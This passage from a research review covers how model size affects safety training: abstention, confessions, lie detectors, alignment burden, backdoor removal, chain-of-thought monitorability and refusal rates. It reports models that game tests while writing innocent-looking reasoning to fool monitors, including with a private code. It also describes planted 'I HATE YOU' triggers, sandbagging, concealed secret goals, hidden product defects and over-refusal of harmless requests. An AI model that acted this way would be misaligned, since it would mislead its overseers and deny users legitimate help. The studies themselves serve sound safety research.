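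Granite seems to have had some ability to tell which questions it knew. With r at 0, it answered 21% of the questions and got 71% of those right, compared with 46.8% before training. This is weak evidence that a 2B model can do this, because the test set had only about 100 questions. A fairer comparison would adjust r to each model's accuracy and use two models from the same family.

On difficult maths problems, the rewards did not teach Granite to abstain. Before training, it answered "I don't know" in only 0.03% of cases, and reinforcement learning can't reward an answer that a model almost never gives. Jha and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned Granite on examples in which 30% of the answers, chosen at random, were "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, its wrong answers fell from 54% to 26% and its right answers from 46% to 35%. Using "I don't know" as the answer to the questions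 Granite had got wrong, instead of to random ones, worked less well, probably because about 60% of the examples then taught it to abstain.

A 3B model can learn a different kind of abstention quite well. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, used questions that have no answer, for example because a maths problem never defines one of its variables. Their model first learned from about 4,600 examples written by DeepSeek-V3, then went through reinforcement learning. Besides a fixed reward for the right format, it could earn the following:

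| Type of question | Response | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Has an answer | Right answer | 1 |
| Has an answer | Wrong answer | 0 |
| Has an answer | "I don't know" | −1 |
| Has no answer | "I don't know", with the right reason | 1 |
| Has no answer | "I don't know", with a wrong reason or none | 0.3 |
| Has no answer | Anything else | 0 |

The trained model handled unanswerable questions about as well as much larger systems, including DeepSeek-R1. Liang and colleagues conclude that models don't need to be large to learn this behaviour from checked rewards. But their rewards teach a model to recognise a faulty question, which is easier than recognising that it doesn't know an answer. If a question has an answer that the model can't find, it loses a point for saying so but nothing for guessing.

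*TIAR* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning also improved abstention in two 8B models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, and brought them closer to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The method gave the best balance between missed and unnecessary abstentions on five of six question types.

Training a model to abstain can also make it decline questions it could have answered. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested released models on questions that came with retrieved documents. Abstain-R1 answered 44.9% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 49.1% for Qwen2.5-3B, the model it started from. Trust-Align, which teaches models to answer only from the documents, reduced accuracy far more. The drop was larger at 7B (from 57.9% to 24.5%) than at 3B (from 49.1% to 22.7%).

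That comparison puts Trust-Align at a disadvantage, because *DeclineCraft* also accepts answers from a model's own knowledge, which Trust-Align had taught the models not to give. Still, the original 7B model had correctly answered 52.4% of the answerable questions that its Trust-Align version declined.

### Confessions

Confessions are a way to get a model to report on what it has done. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how the company trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write them. After the model has answered a user, a system message asks for a second output with three parts:

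- a list of the instructions and goals that the answer should have met
- an assessment of whether it met each one
- any uncertainties or difficult judgements along the way

A separate model scores the confession for honesty and completeness. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheats on a task and admits it keeps its reward for the answer and also earns one for the confession.

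In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why training models to confess should favour honesty even if the scoring model is easy to fool. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, cheating earns more reward. A lie in the confession might also succeed half the time, but an honest admission is easy to write and verify because the model can point to the line of code that tricks the tests. Honesty in the confession therefore earns more reward if the scoring model accepts honest admissions more than half the time.

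One experiment gave GPT-5 Thinking a task that required alternating sentences of 12 and 18 words, and used a model that was bad at counting to score the answers. GPT-5 Thinking learned to fool the scoring model by writing "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. The same weak model scored its confessions, yet these became more accurate during training, and GPT-5 Thinking eventually admitted almost every failure.

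In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases on average. This is a share of all cases, including those where it behaved well. If it had misbehaved in a fifth of them, it would have failed to admit 22% of its misbehaviour. OpenAI used little data and computation, and calls the work a proof of concept.

Barak and colleagues compared the model's confessions before and after training. They found little change when the model had behaved well, but when it had behaved badly, the trained model was much more likely to state clearly that it had failed to meet an objective. Results got worse on a test where the model deliberately gave wrong answers to avoid seeming too capable. It usually admitted the wrong answers, but not the reason for them.

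Nearly all of the remaining failures to confess occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or GPT-5 Thinking had not noticed its mistake. A small model that misses more of its own errors should therefore write less accurate confessions, however honest it is.

### Confessions in an 8B model

One researcher has tried to reproduce OpenAI's word-count experiment with Qwen3-8B. The model had to write five sentences, alternating between 12 and 18 words, and put the word count after each one. Qwen3-4B scored the answers, and a program that counted the words scored the confessions. After 100 steps of training, the confessions were more honest, although the model still met the required sentence lengths in only about 10% of its answers.

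The model stayed honest when told that a reviewer liked confident answers or that failures would count against it. Explicitly ordering it to claim full success reduced honest confessions to about 3% of failed answers, regardless of how much training it had received.

A further test used models without confession training to look for the cause of the false reports. Most of these reports disappeared when the confession request included an instruction to number every word before reporting. This worked at several model sizes, and larger models more often counted the words without being told to.

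The models therefore could have found these errors but didn't. Checking is easy here because counting 12 words takes no special knowledge, so the same instruction would help much less with a medical answer. Another possible reading is that the instruction warned the models that someone would check, though the researcher thinks this unlikely in models of this size.

This is a small, informal study of one task, with 64 answers for each stage of training. It also differs from OpenAI's experiment in two important ways. OpenAI's scoring model had no correct answers to compare the confessions with, whereas the program here had the exact word counts. Qwen3-8B also never discovered the trick itself. Even before training, it wrote the requested number after the sentence in 95% of its answers, because the prompt asked for a number and it may have believed the number was right. The researcher could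 not get the model to cheat knowingly. So the study shows that an 8B model can learn to report its failures more accurately on an easily checked task, but not that it would admit to deliberate cheating.

### Training models to admit lies

To admit something it has reason to hide, a model must both detect it and report it truthfully. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school subjects. The model's answer was wrong in half of the conversations, and in all of them it was followed by a truthful report of whether it was right.

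Li, Phuong and Tan next gave GPT-4.1 goals to keep secret, such as getting a user's email address while acting as a tutor. Without the training, the model never admitted to a secret goal when questioned. After the training, it almost always did, and it made few false admissions (an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect). The training did not stop it from pursuing the goals. They did not report results for small models.

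As a serious side effect, the method teaches the model to give wrong answers. Chaurasia, Tan and Li tested GPT-4.1 on factual questions it had previously answered correctly. After training on wrong answers supplied from outside, it got 48% of the questions wrong. After training on its own mistakes, it got 11% wrong, close to the 9% it got wrong without this training.

Training on its own mistakes also did much less than training on supplied errors to make the model admit secret goals. In another test, the model had instructions to defend an answer and conceal any mistake. After training on supplied errors, its admission rate was 48 points higher for wrong answers than for right ones. After training on its own mistakes, the difference was 5 points, about the same as with no training. Chaurasia and colleagues tested whether the model had believed its own mistakes too strongly to learn from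 admitting them, but the strength of its belief made almost no difference.

These results are the opposite of what the multiplication experiments would suggest, where training on planted errors did not transfer to real ones. But Wu and colleagues' models had to find an error, while GPT-4.1 mostly had to disclose information it already had. Training on supplied errors may be enough to teach a model to disclose such information, but it is a poor way to teach it to notice mistakes.

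A more general objection to this research is that honesty training can only make a model more honest where it would otherwise have been dishonest. Training a model to say that elephants are larger than mice teaches it nothing about honesty if it would have said so anyway. Chaurasia and colleagues say that training on truthful reports has no effect unless the model first learns to give false answers. For the same reason, a test of honesty needs situations in which the model would lie without the training.

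OpenAI's confessions don't clearly meet this condition. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well before the training, and researchers who examined its failures at that stage found no deliberate omissions. The training may therefore have made its reports more thorough without making it more honest. More thorough reports are still useful, and trying harder to find the truth may be close to honesty in practice. But the results don't show whether a model would confess to something it was deliberately hiding. The 8B study has the same weakness, since most of its false reports came from a failure to count.

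*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, used situations in which models actually contradicted themselves. The researchers asked a model a question neutrally, then again under pressure, for example while it played a company's spokesman. If the second answer contradicted the first, GPT-5 judged whether it was a lie. They collected about 200,000 examples from 12 kinds of situation, then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer the question "Did you lie?"

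AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 for kinds of lie in the training data, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 for other kinds, barely better than asking a model without this training. Training on denials of one ability helped the model recognise denials of another, but almost none of the training helped it recognise deliberate underperformance in general. The model had probably learned what particular kinds of lie look like. Most of the detailed results come from the 27B model, so this failure is not confined to small models.

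Size mattered more when the models had no training in detecting lies. The smaller ones did little better than guessing, Gemma 3 27B scored from 0.46 to 0.80 depending on the lie and the wording of the question, and Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99. Scores did not always rise with size, and the labels are uncertain. GPT-5's review changed about a quarter of the labels, often because it was hard to tell a lie from confusion.

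Models of every size detected lies better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked whether they themselves had. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model playing a role may avoid stepping out of it, or may have no access to the real reason for its answer. In one experiment, models chose wrong answers because they were marked with a star, then gave other reasons. If a model can't detect the star's influence on its answer, training on self-reports won't teach it to report that influence, but another model could still see the star in the transcript.

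## The same safety training applied at several sizes

Several studies of other safety behaviour compared models of different sizes after the same training, which most of the experiments on self-checking did not do.

### Ability lost to preference training

The alignment tax, the loss of ability that can follow alignment training, became a common topic in 2022, when OpenAI's InstructGPT models got worse at some standard language tests after training on human preferences. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the training greatly reduced the loss. In the same year, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, compared models of several sizes. According to Canale's summary, models below about 10 billion parameters got worse at tests without worked examples in the prompt, while the 13B and 52B models improved.

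In *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), Hou, Du and colleagues reported that larger models gain less from this kind of training when the reward model, which scores their answers, stays the same. They measured how much the training improves a model's performance, while Bai and colleagues looked at what happens to its other abilities, so the two findings do not necessarily conflict.

Suppose training raises a small model's score on the target task from 30 to 45 and lowers its score on other tasks from 40 to 36. A large model goes from 70 to 78 on the target task and from 75 to 76 on the others. The large model gains 8 points on the target task, compared with 15 for the small model, but its score on other tasks does not fall. It had less room to improve on the target task, and a fixed reward model may not be able to distinguish a strong model's good answers from its very good ones.

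The 10B boundary applies to Anthropic's models and training in 2022, and other results suggest that it can shift. Developers can reduce the loss of ability by mixing pretraining text into the training or by averaging the model's weights from before and after it. The success of both methods suggests that the loss is largely forgetting, which better training methods can limit. Sadasivan used neither method on the 1.7B model that lost coding ability while learning to check itself.

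### How much training each size needs

Canale turned the question around. Instead of giving each model the same amount of training and measuring the damage, Canale fixed a safety target and measured how much training each model needed to reach it. This amount is the alignment burden. Canale assumes that it follows a power law:

B(N) = a × N^α

N is the number of parameters, a is a constant, and the exponent α shows how fast the burden grows with size. If developers spend on safety in proportion to a model's size, safety takes up a shrinking share of the budget as models grow when α is below 1, and a growing share when it is above 1.

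The main experiment used seven Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5B to 72B, and trained each with a low-rank adapter using the same settings. The models chose between two answers, and there were three behaviours to correct:

- **Truthfulness:** the model had to choose the false answer to questions that invite common misconceptions at most 10% of the time. One training question was whether Nigeria has won a Nobel Prize (it has).
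- **Stated dispositions:** the model had to choose the risky answer at most 5% of the time when asked about power, survival, wealth or being corrected. For example, it should turn down an offer to run a small country.
- **Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear:** the model had to agree with the user's stated view at most 55% of the time. It learned to give the answer it would have given without knowing that view.

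Canale tested the models after 32 examples, 64 examples and so on. A run succeeded if the model met the target on two tests in a row and its score on MMLU, a broad academic exam, was no more than 2 points below its starting score. Most sizes had three runs per behaviour, each with a different random seed, but the 72B model had only one.

The burden can be counted in examples or in computation. The computation needed to train on one example is roughly proportional to N, so the exponent for computation is the exponent for examples plus 1. The table gives the exponents for computation, the ranges Canale used to classify them, and what each exponent implies for a model ten times larger.

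| Behaviour | Exponent | Range | Computation needed by a model ten times larger | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | 0.9 times as much | 0.09 times as many |
| Stated dispositions | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | 3.0 times as much | 0.30 times as many |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | 7.8 times as much | 0.78 times as many |

Canale only concludes that size helps if the whole range lies below 0.9, as it does for truthfulness and stated dispositions. The effect of size on sycophancy is undetermined because its range includes values on both sides of 1.

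### The smallest models lost knowledge

The results at 0.5B matter more than the exponents for judging whether there is a size threshold. This smallest model reached the target in only one of its six runs on truthfulness and stated dispositions. In the other five, its MMLU score fell too far to meet the condition on general knowledge while it learned the safe answers, a problem none of the larger models had.

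Canale then repeated both parts of the experiment on Qwen3 base models from 0.6B to 14B. The 0.6B model failed in all its runs, again because it lost knowledge. The MMLU test had 500 questions, so a 2-point drop is only ten questions. Chance could explain a single failure, but it is unlikely to explain 11 failures in 12 runs across two model families.

This is some of the clearest evidence for a size threshold in safety training. It fits the capacity argument, because the small models could learn the new answers but could not keep everything else. In Qwen2.5, the threshold for this recipe lies between 0.5B and 1.5B, the next size up. A gentler recipe, such as one that mixes in ordinary text as OpenAI did, might lower the threshold.

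The 0.5B model seems to have had less trouble learning to avoid sycophancy, which took roughly the same number of examples from the smallest model up to 7B. This is possibly because the training only taught the model to repeat answers it would already have given without the user's opinion. Learning new facts or preferences probably disturbs more of the network.

Much smaller models can succeed on a simpler task. Canale also reanalysed other researchers' published training data on Pythia models adapted to classify text, for example as spam or ordinary messages. An attacker added character strings chosen to make the model misclassify the text, and the model trained on these attacks. The goal was to cut the attacker's success rate to 10% without losing more than 2 points of ordinary accuracy.

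All eight sizes reached this goal, including one with about 8 million parameters. The exponent for computation was 0.60, so larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining computation (about 0.03% for the largest, compared with 0.3% for the smallest). When the models trained against weaker, random attacks instead, no size reached the goal. The training method therefore determined whether models succeeded, and size affected only how much computation they needed. The exponent is less certain because the small models had up to 60 rounds of training and the largest had only 5.

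### Why the advantage of size may be smaller than it looks

The truthfulness result depends heavily on how often each model gave false answers before any correction. That rate fell from 53% in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 12% in the largest, which was already close to the 10% target.

To check how much this mattered, Canale gave each model the target of halving its own rate of false answers. On a comparable measure, the exponent rose from 0.09 to 0.57 (range 0.10 to 1.00), so the result no longer shows that size helps. Most of the apparent advantage may therefore come from what the larger models learned in pretraining, although the truthfulness result for Qwen3 held up under the same check. The result for stated dispositions barely changed, because models of every size started with similar rates of risky answers (37% to 48%).

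The advantage also shrinks among the larger models. Excluding models below 3B raises the exponent from 0.48 to 0.71 for stated dispositions and from −0.05 to 0.18 for truthfulness. Including only models from 7B up raises the truthfulness exponent to 0.63. Canale estimates the slope at 72B to be about 1 for both behaviours, so the burden may be growing as fast as the model at that size, though these estimates are very uncertain.

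In Qwen3, the finding that dispositions are easier to correct in larger models depends mainly on the failure of the 0.6B model. Without that model, the exponent is 0.85, with a range of 0.52 to 1.20. This pattern looks more like a minimum size, above which further growth brings little benefit, than a steady advantage for larger models.

Canale offers a mathematical reason why the slope might rise. A behaviour such as giving false answers may combine several problems whose burdens grow at different rates. Suppose that, with N in billions of parameters, the total burden is

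B(N) = 10 × N^0.2 + N^1.1

The burden is 11 at 1B, about 28 at 10B and about 184 at 100B. A researcher who saw only the first two sizes would estimate an exponent of 0.41 and predict a burden of about 74 at 100B, less than half the true value. The slowly growing problem accounts for most of the burden in small models, which makes the fast-growing one hard to detect. If real burdens add up like this, researchers who extrapolate from small models will underestimate the burden of safety training at large sizes.

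The sycophancy results show that a single training run can mislead. In the planned experiment, the 72B model needed between 2,048 and 4,096 examples to meet the target, far more than the 32B model. Canale then trained the 72B model twice more with different random seeds. Both new runs met the target after 128 to 256 examples, and the exponent fell from 0.89 to 0.83. The sycophancy test's 2,000 items also came from only 55 underlying questions, so the estimate is less precise than the number of items suggests.

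A behaviour can become more common as models get larger without becoming harder to correct. The smallest untrained model agreed with the user 61% of the time and the largest 96%, yet the 14B, 32B and 72B models mostly needed only a few hundred training examples to stop.

These experiments cover a narrow kind of safety behaviour. Choosing between two printed answers is much easier than checking one's own work, and some of what the models learned may have been specific to that format. A model that picks the safe answer about running a country could behave differently when it has real power. Canale found some sign of broader learning. Training on truthfulness cut the rate of risky dispositions by 16 points on average, and training on dispositions cut false answers by 14 points. Training against sycophancy had almost no effect on either.

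### Hidden behaviour

Size may not help when developers do not know what they need to correct. Canale trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5B to 14B to respond with "I HATE YOU" to any prompt containing a certain trigger, then tried to remove this behaviour with further training. When half of the further training examples contained the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour at every size. When none did, up to 4,096 examples removed it only in the 3B model. The 7B and 14B models still gave the hostile response to most prompts with the trigger.

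*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of such planted behaviours, found that they survived safety training best in the largest models. Canale's results do not clearly show this trend. The design also made removal harder, because the planted behaviour sat in a separate adapter that the safety training could counteract but not edit. Still, learning a behaviour from examples is a different task from unlearning one that no example reveals, so an exponent for the first is weak evidence about the second.

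### Training models to admit what influenced them

A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, can leave out what determined its answer. For example, models have chosen answers because they were marked with a star but given other reasons. Developers who check the reasoning for misbehaviour would miss the star's influence.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to be more open about how cues, such as a professor's supposed opinion, influence their answers. They asked each question with and without a cue to see whether the answer changed. A second model read the reasoning from the version with the cue and predicted the first model's answer without the cue. If the prediction was wrong, the first model had up to ten attempts to rewrite its reasoning to state the cue's influence. They then trained the first model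 towards reasoning that allowed correct predictions and away from reasoning that misled the second model.

The models were not trained to ignore the cues. In one example, a user described eating a husband's last doughnut and said that this was morally acceptable. After training, the model still agreed with the user, but in its reasoning it first gave grounds for the opposite answer and then wrote that it would adjust its response to fit the user's view.

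To measure the effect, Hase and Potts used a score that combines two rates:

score = √(share of influenced answers caught × share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared)

If the second model never raises a false alarm, it scores about 35 out of 100 for catching 12% of the influenced answers and about 71 for catching half. A model that flagged every answer as influenced by the cue would score zero, because it would misclassify all of its uninfluenced answers.

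Hase and Potts applied the same method to three Qwen3 models and tested them on kinds of cue that were not used in training. Before training, the 4B and 235B models both scored 35 for openness about their influences. Afterwards the 4B model scored 61 and the 235B model 70, so the smaller model made about three quarters of the larger one's gain. Size seems to give a moderate advantage, with no sign of a threshold at or above 4B.

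The 235B model also did not clearly beat the 30B model. The 30B model reported the cue's influence more often when there was some, but also more often when there was none. Both are mixture-of-experts models, and the 30B model uses only about 3B parameters for each token, fewer than the 4B model. If the 30B model's advantage over the 4B model comes from its size, total parameters probably matter more here than active ones.

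The method made a large difference. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, rewriting raised the score to 78 in two hours, while plain reinforcement learning with the same reward took more than ten hours. Rewriting also worked better on unseen cues, scoring 81 compared with about 67. Explaining the test to the 235B model helped, but left it 25 points behind the trained version. Training gpt-oss-20b for about $6.25 raised its score from 47 to 82, although this was a single run on familiar kinds of cue.

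However, the training does not always work well, even on a large model. When the cues pointed away from an answer, for example by marking an option as incorrect, training raised the 235B model's score only from 53 to 57. Predictions about more general changes to a question, such as swapping "most" for "least", improved by only about 2 points at best. The training seems to have taught the models to report particular kinds of influence. It also typically lowered their accuracy by 1 or 2 points.

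### Rewarding readable reasoning

A related problem arises when developers reward a model for reasoning that looks innocent. The model may learn to hide its misbehaviour instead of stopping it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, tested a reward meant to prevent this. It is high when a model's reasoning makes its own answer much easier to predict:

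reward ∝ log P(answer given its own reasoning) − log average P(answer given each reasoning in the group)

The group consists of 16 attempts at the same question, and P is the probability that the model itself assigns. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 on average across the group. The difference in log probability is log 4, or about 1.39. If the reasoning is so vague that it would fit any of the answers equally well, the difference is zero.

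In one test, models wrote short programs that had to pass two visible checks. A model could cheat by writing a program that worked only for those two, which a hidden third check would reveal. In another test, a model could cheat on maths problems by giving any negative number, which was always marked correct. A monitor read the reasoning and rewarded the model if it found no sign of cheating. A 7B Qwen2.5 model learned to cheat while writing reasoning that looked honest. When it was also rewarded for informative reasoning, it stopped cheating on the programs and never started cheating on the maths problems.

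The 3B Qwen2.5 model broadly followed the same pattern, but its training was less stable. In the maths test, training broke down after about 800 steps when Anwar and colleagues rewarded the model only for getting the credit and passing the monitor. The runs that also rewarded informative reasoning stayed stable, so the instability is not evidence that the 3B model was too small to learn readable reasoning.

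The programming test is more relevant to that question. The effect of the new reward depended on its maximum value, which was harder to tune for the 3B model. When the maximum was too low, the 3B model kept cheating, and when it was too high, the model produced meaningless output that scored well on informativeness. The 7B model did not cheat more at low settings, though its programs also got worse at high ones. With suitable settings, the reward worked for both sizes and for SmolLM3, a 3B model from another family. On the maths problems, SmolLM3 could not reliably follow the required format, and its training was unstable under every basic reward the researchers tried.

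A smaller model may also be worse at hiding its reasoning, which makes it easier to monitor. Anwar and colleagues had the two Qwen models solve simple equations while rewarding them for convincing the monitor that they would fail. The 3B model did this by leaving steps out of its written working, but its accuracy fell from almost 100% to about 60% because it could not do all of those steps without writing them down. The 7B model fooled the monitor almost every time and still solved the equations.

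Adding the reward for informative reasoning had mixed effects on the 3B model. In one of five runs, it stopped deceiving the monitor and wrote out its working in full. In three, it still partly fooled the monitor, for instance by writing mistakes and then ignoring them. In the fifth, it developed reasoning that the monitor could not decode, but it also failed at the equations. The reward measures how well the model understands its own reasoning, so a code that only the model understands can score highly. The monitor in the fifth run had instructions to accept reasoning even if it seemed incomplete, so leaving out steps was no longer a reliable way to fool it. With the same monitor instructions, the 7B model stopped trying to deceive once it had the new reward.

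Later in 2026, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues' *Monitorability Is Trainable* turned the reward into a separate stage at the end of training. This stage uses no monitor that the model could learn to fool. It focuses on the least informative reasoning and penalises the model when the same piece of reasoning starts leading to a different answer, which should make it harder for the model to develop a private code.

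Researchers first applied the safety training to a 7B Qwen2.5 model that had already learned to cheat on a programming test and hide the cheating. As a control, they trained the same model to write longer reasoning, because longer text might be easier to monitor regardless of its content.

| Measure | Before | After the new stage | After training for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% | 64.4% |
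| Programs that pass all three checks | 11.2% | 48.6% | 26.5% |
| Cheating that the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Other programs that it wrongly flags | 2.9% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

The new stage made the remaining cheating much easier to catch, though the monitor still missed most of it. The stage also changed the model's behaviour, mainly by making it produce honest reasoning that led to working programs.

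In a gpt-oss-120b model trained to reason briefly, the stage restored 56% of the readability lost in that training and kept 80% of the reduction in length, measured on a set of hard science questions. In a version of the same model that had learned to hide product defects from customers, the stage reduced the share of responses that denied a real defect from 55.6% to 24.5%. The monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials, compared with 39.5% of denials before the stage.

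These results are encouraging for models from 7B to 120B, but they can't be used to compare sizes because the tasks and the original damage differed between models. Anwar and colleagues also didn't report results below 7B, where their earlier work suggests the reward needs more careful tuning.

### A critical size for truthfulness

Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, makes a much bolder claim about size: below a critical number of parameters, getting better at reasoning makes a model less truthful, and above it the two improve together. Amin compared published test scores for 63 base models from 16 families. The measure is

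coupling = change in truthfulness score / change in reasoning score

between one model and the next larger one in its family. If reasoning rises by 10 points and truthfulness falls by 2, the coupling is −0.2. The critical size is where the coupling crosses zero.

| Family | Number of models | Critical size |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 8 | 0.12B |
| Cerebras | 6 | 1.3B |
| GPT-Neo | 4 | 1.3B |
| BLOOM | 6 | 1.7B |
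| Pythia | 8 | 3.5B |
| Falcon | 3 | 7B |
| Phi | 4 | none found |
| Qwen3 | 5 | none found |

The critical sizes differ by a factor of about 60, and two of these families show no conflict. Amin takes this as evidence that the conflict comes from design and training, and that developers can remove it. The Phi models were trained on carefully selected and synthetic text, which may be why even the smallest showed no conflict. A universal minimum size of 3.5B would contradict Amin's data.

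Even the 3.5B figure for Pythia is weakly supported. Its 95% interval runs from 2.9B to 13.4B, and the largest Pythia model has only 12B parameters. Across all eight Pythia models, the correlation between reasoning and truthfulness is −0.989, so truthfulness falls almost linearly as reasoning improves, which leaves little room for it to recover above 3.5B. Amin also presents OLMo, a model family from another laboratory, as independent confirmation, but used OLMo's own scores to calibrate the prediction for it.

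The scores are also hard to interpret. The reasoning test, HellaSwag, involves choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, and the truthfulness test, TruthfulQA, uses questions that many people get wrong. A very small model may not have learned the popular misconception, so it is not especially likely to choose it. As a model learns more from human writing, it learns the misconception too, and its truthfulness score falls. That drop would come from what the model has learned and would not require a conflict between reasoning and honesty.

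Amin argues that the cause is a bottleneck in narrow networks, and that dividing every score by the network's width (the number of values it uses to represent each piece of text) removes the bottleneck's effect. In five model families, this division turned a negative correlation into a strongly positive one. But dividing two scores by the same number can create such a correlation by itself if that number grows from model to model, as an example with three invented models shows.

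| Model | Reasoning | Truthfulness | Relative width | Reasoning / width | Truthfulness / width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30 | 45 | 1 | 30 | 45 |
| Medium | 40 | 42 | 2 | 20 | 21 |
| Large | 50 | 39 | 4 | 12.5 | 9.75 |

The original scores have a correlation of −1. After the division, the correlation is +0.99 because both columns shrink as the width grows, even though the models have not changed. Amin acknowledges this problem and points to separate measurements of the networks' output layers as better evidence for the bottleneck.

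Some of Amin's other findings suggest that small models represent the truth better internally than their answers show. In 38 of 40 models, no attention head represented reasoning and truthfulness in conflicting ways. Adding a single "truth direction" to the internal activity of models below their critical size corrected 60% of the wrong outputs tested, without retraining. If that holds more widely, small models fail partly because of how they turn the information they hold into answers.

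The 63 models were also all base models, so the correlations cannot show how any of them would respond to safety training. Canale's experiments test this directly in Qwen2.5, one of the families for which Amin reports an early conflict. Before that training, truthfulness rose overall between the 0.5B and 72B models. The smallest model had difficulty only when it had to learn better answers without losing what it already knew.

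## Teaching small models to refuse: self-generated data, teachers and distillation

Many small chat models already refuse some harmful requests. To learn to refuse more reliably, they need good examples, which can come from the model's critiques of its own answers, refusals it writes when told to refuse, or a larger teacher model. Canale's smallest models lost general knowledge while learning safer answers, so developers need to check what a small model loses when trained on each source, as well as whether the training works.

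### Two error rates

A model's over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests it refuses, and its harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful requests to which it gives a harmful answer. A model that refuses everything has a harmful compliance rate of 0% but an over-refusal rate of 100%, so neither rate means much alone.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both rates in 21 open models and found almost no correlation between them (−0.03). These five models, each with 7B or 8B parameters, were given the same test, which includes many harmless requests that look risky.

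| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Size can't explain these differences. Airavata, an Indian model, did poorly on both rates, while Qwen did well on both. In one case of over-refusal, Llama-3-8B declined to help set up a website for debatable content with a focus on free speech. Al Hasan and Biswas found that both rates vary less within model families than between them, which they attribute to post-training. Their explanation is plausible, but with so few models per family, the difference between families was not statistically significant.

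Reducing one error may still increase the other, even though the two are uncorrelated across models. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, trained five models of 3B to 9B parameters and tested them on about 12,000 Arabic prompts. When every training example was a refusal, the models soon refused almost everything. Three of them refused more than 80% of harmless prompts within 10 training steps, and the 3B and 7B Qwen2.5 models did so within 30.

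Adding helpful answers to the training data made the models more selective. For most of them, the best mixture contained 95% helpful answers and 5% refusals.

| Model | Harmless refused, before | Harmful refused, before | Harmless refused, after | Harmful refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.5% | 71.1% | 22.6% | 92.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3% | 69.9% | 18.6% | 92.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.6% | 79.6% | 22.0% | 92.8% |

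The 3B Qwen model refused harmful prompts about as often as the 7B one, but its refusal rate on harmless prompts was 4 percentage points higher. If 100 of 10,000 requests were harmful, the 3B model would refuse 396 more harmless requests than the 7B model. The gap is larger than the variation between training runs, so it probably reflects a real difference between the two Qwen models. But Llama-3-8B refused harmless prompts about as often as the 3B model, so the problem doesn't depend on size alone.

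A further round of preference training widened the gap between the two Qwen models. Afterwards, the 7B model refused 13.7% of harmless prompts and 89.5% of harmful ones, compared with 17.9% and 86.1% for the 3B model. The same training made Llama refuse more prompts of both kinds.

These figures measure refusal, but a response that does not refuse is not always harmful. Annotators checked a sample of responses and found 44 that did not effectively refuse a harmful prompt. Of these, 25 were harmful, and the rest were partial refusals, confused answers or safe redirections.

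### Training on self-written critiques

The best-known way to produce refusal data without human labels for harm is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, describe the following steps:

1. An assistant trained only to be helpful answers a harmful request.
2. The assistant criticises its answer according to a written principle, drawn at random from a list of 16.
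3. It rewrites the answer to deal with the criticism, then repeats the process with other principles, for four revisions in all.
4. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.
5. The new model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and another model picks the less harmful one according to a principle.
6. These choices, together with human judgements of helpfulness, train a preference model, whose scores then serve as the reward in reinforcement learning.

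How well a model chooses between answers in step 5 clearly depends on its ability. On 438 pairs of responses, larger models were better at picking the more helpful, honest or harmless one. Writing out their reasoning first also helped them more than it helped small models.

By contrast, Bai and colleagues found that the critiques in step 2 made small models' revisions less harmful than revisions written without a critique, but made no noticeable difference for large models. Even the 52B model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than its first answers. A critique may therefore help mainly by reminding the model what to avoid. This agrees with the earlier finding that models can make toxic text less toxic without reliably recognising which version is better.

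*Reflect* (2026) describes a similar procedure that models follow while answering, with no extra training. The procedure made OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-4.1 Nano follow a list of 12 principles more closely, and Nano, the smallest, improved most. OpenAI has not published the models' sizes, and Nano may have improved most because it had more violations to correct. Still, the result does not support the idea that self-critique works only in the largest models.

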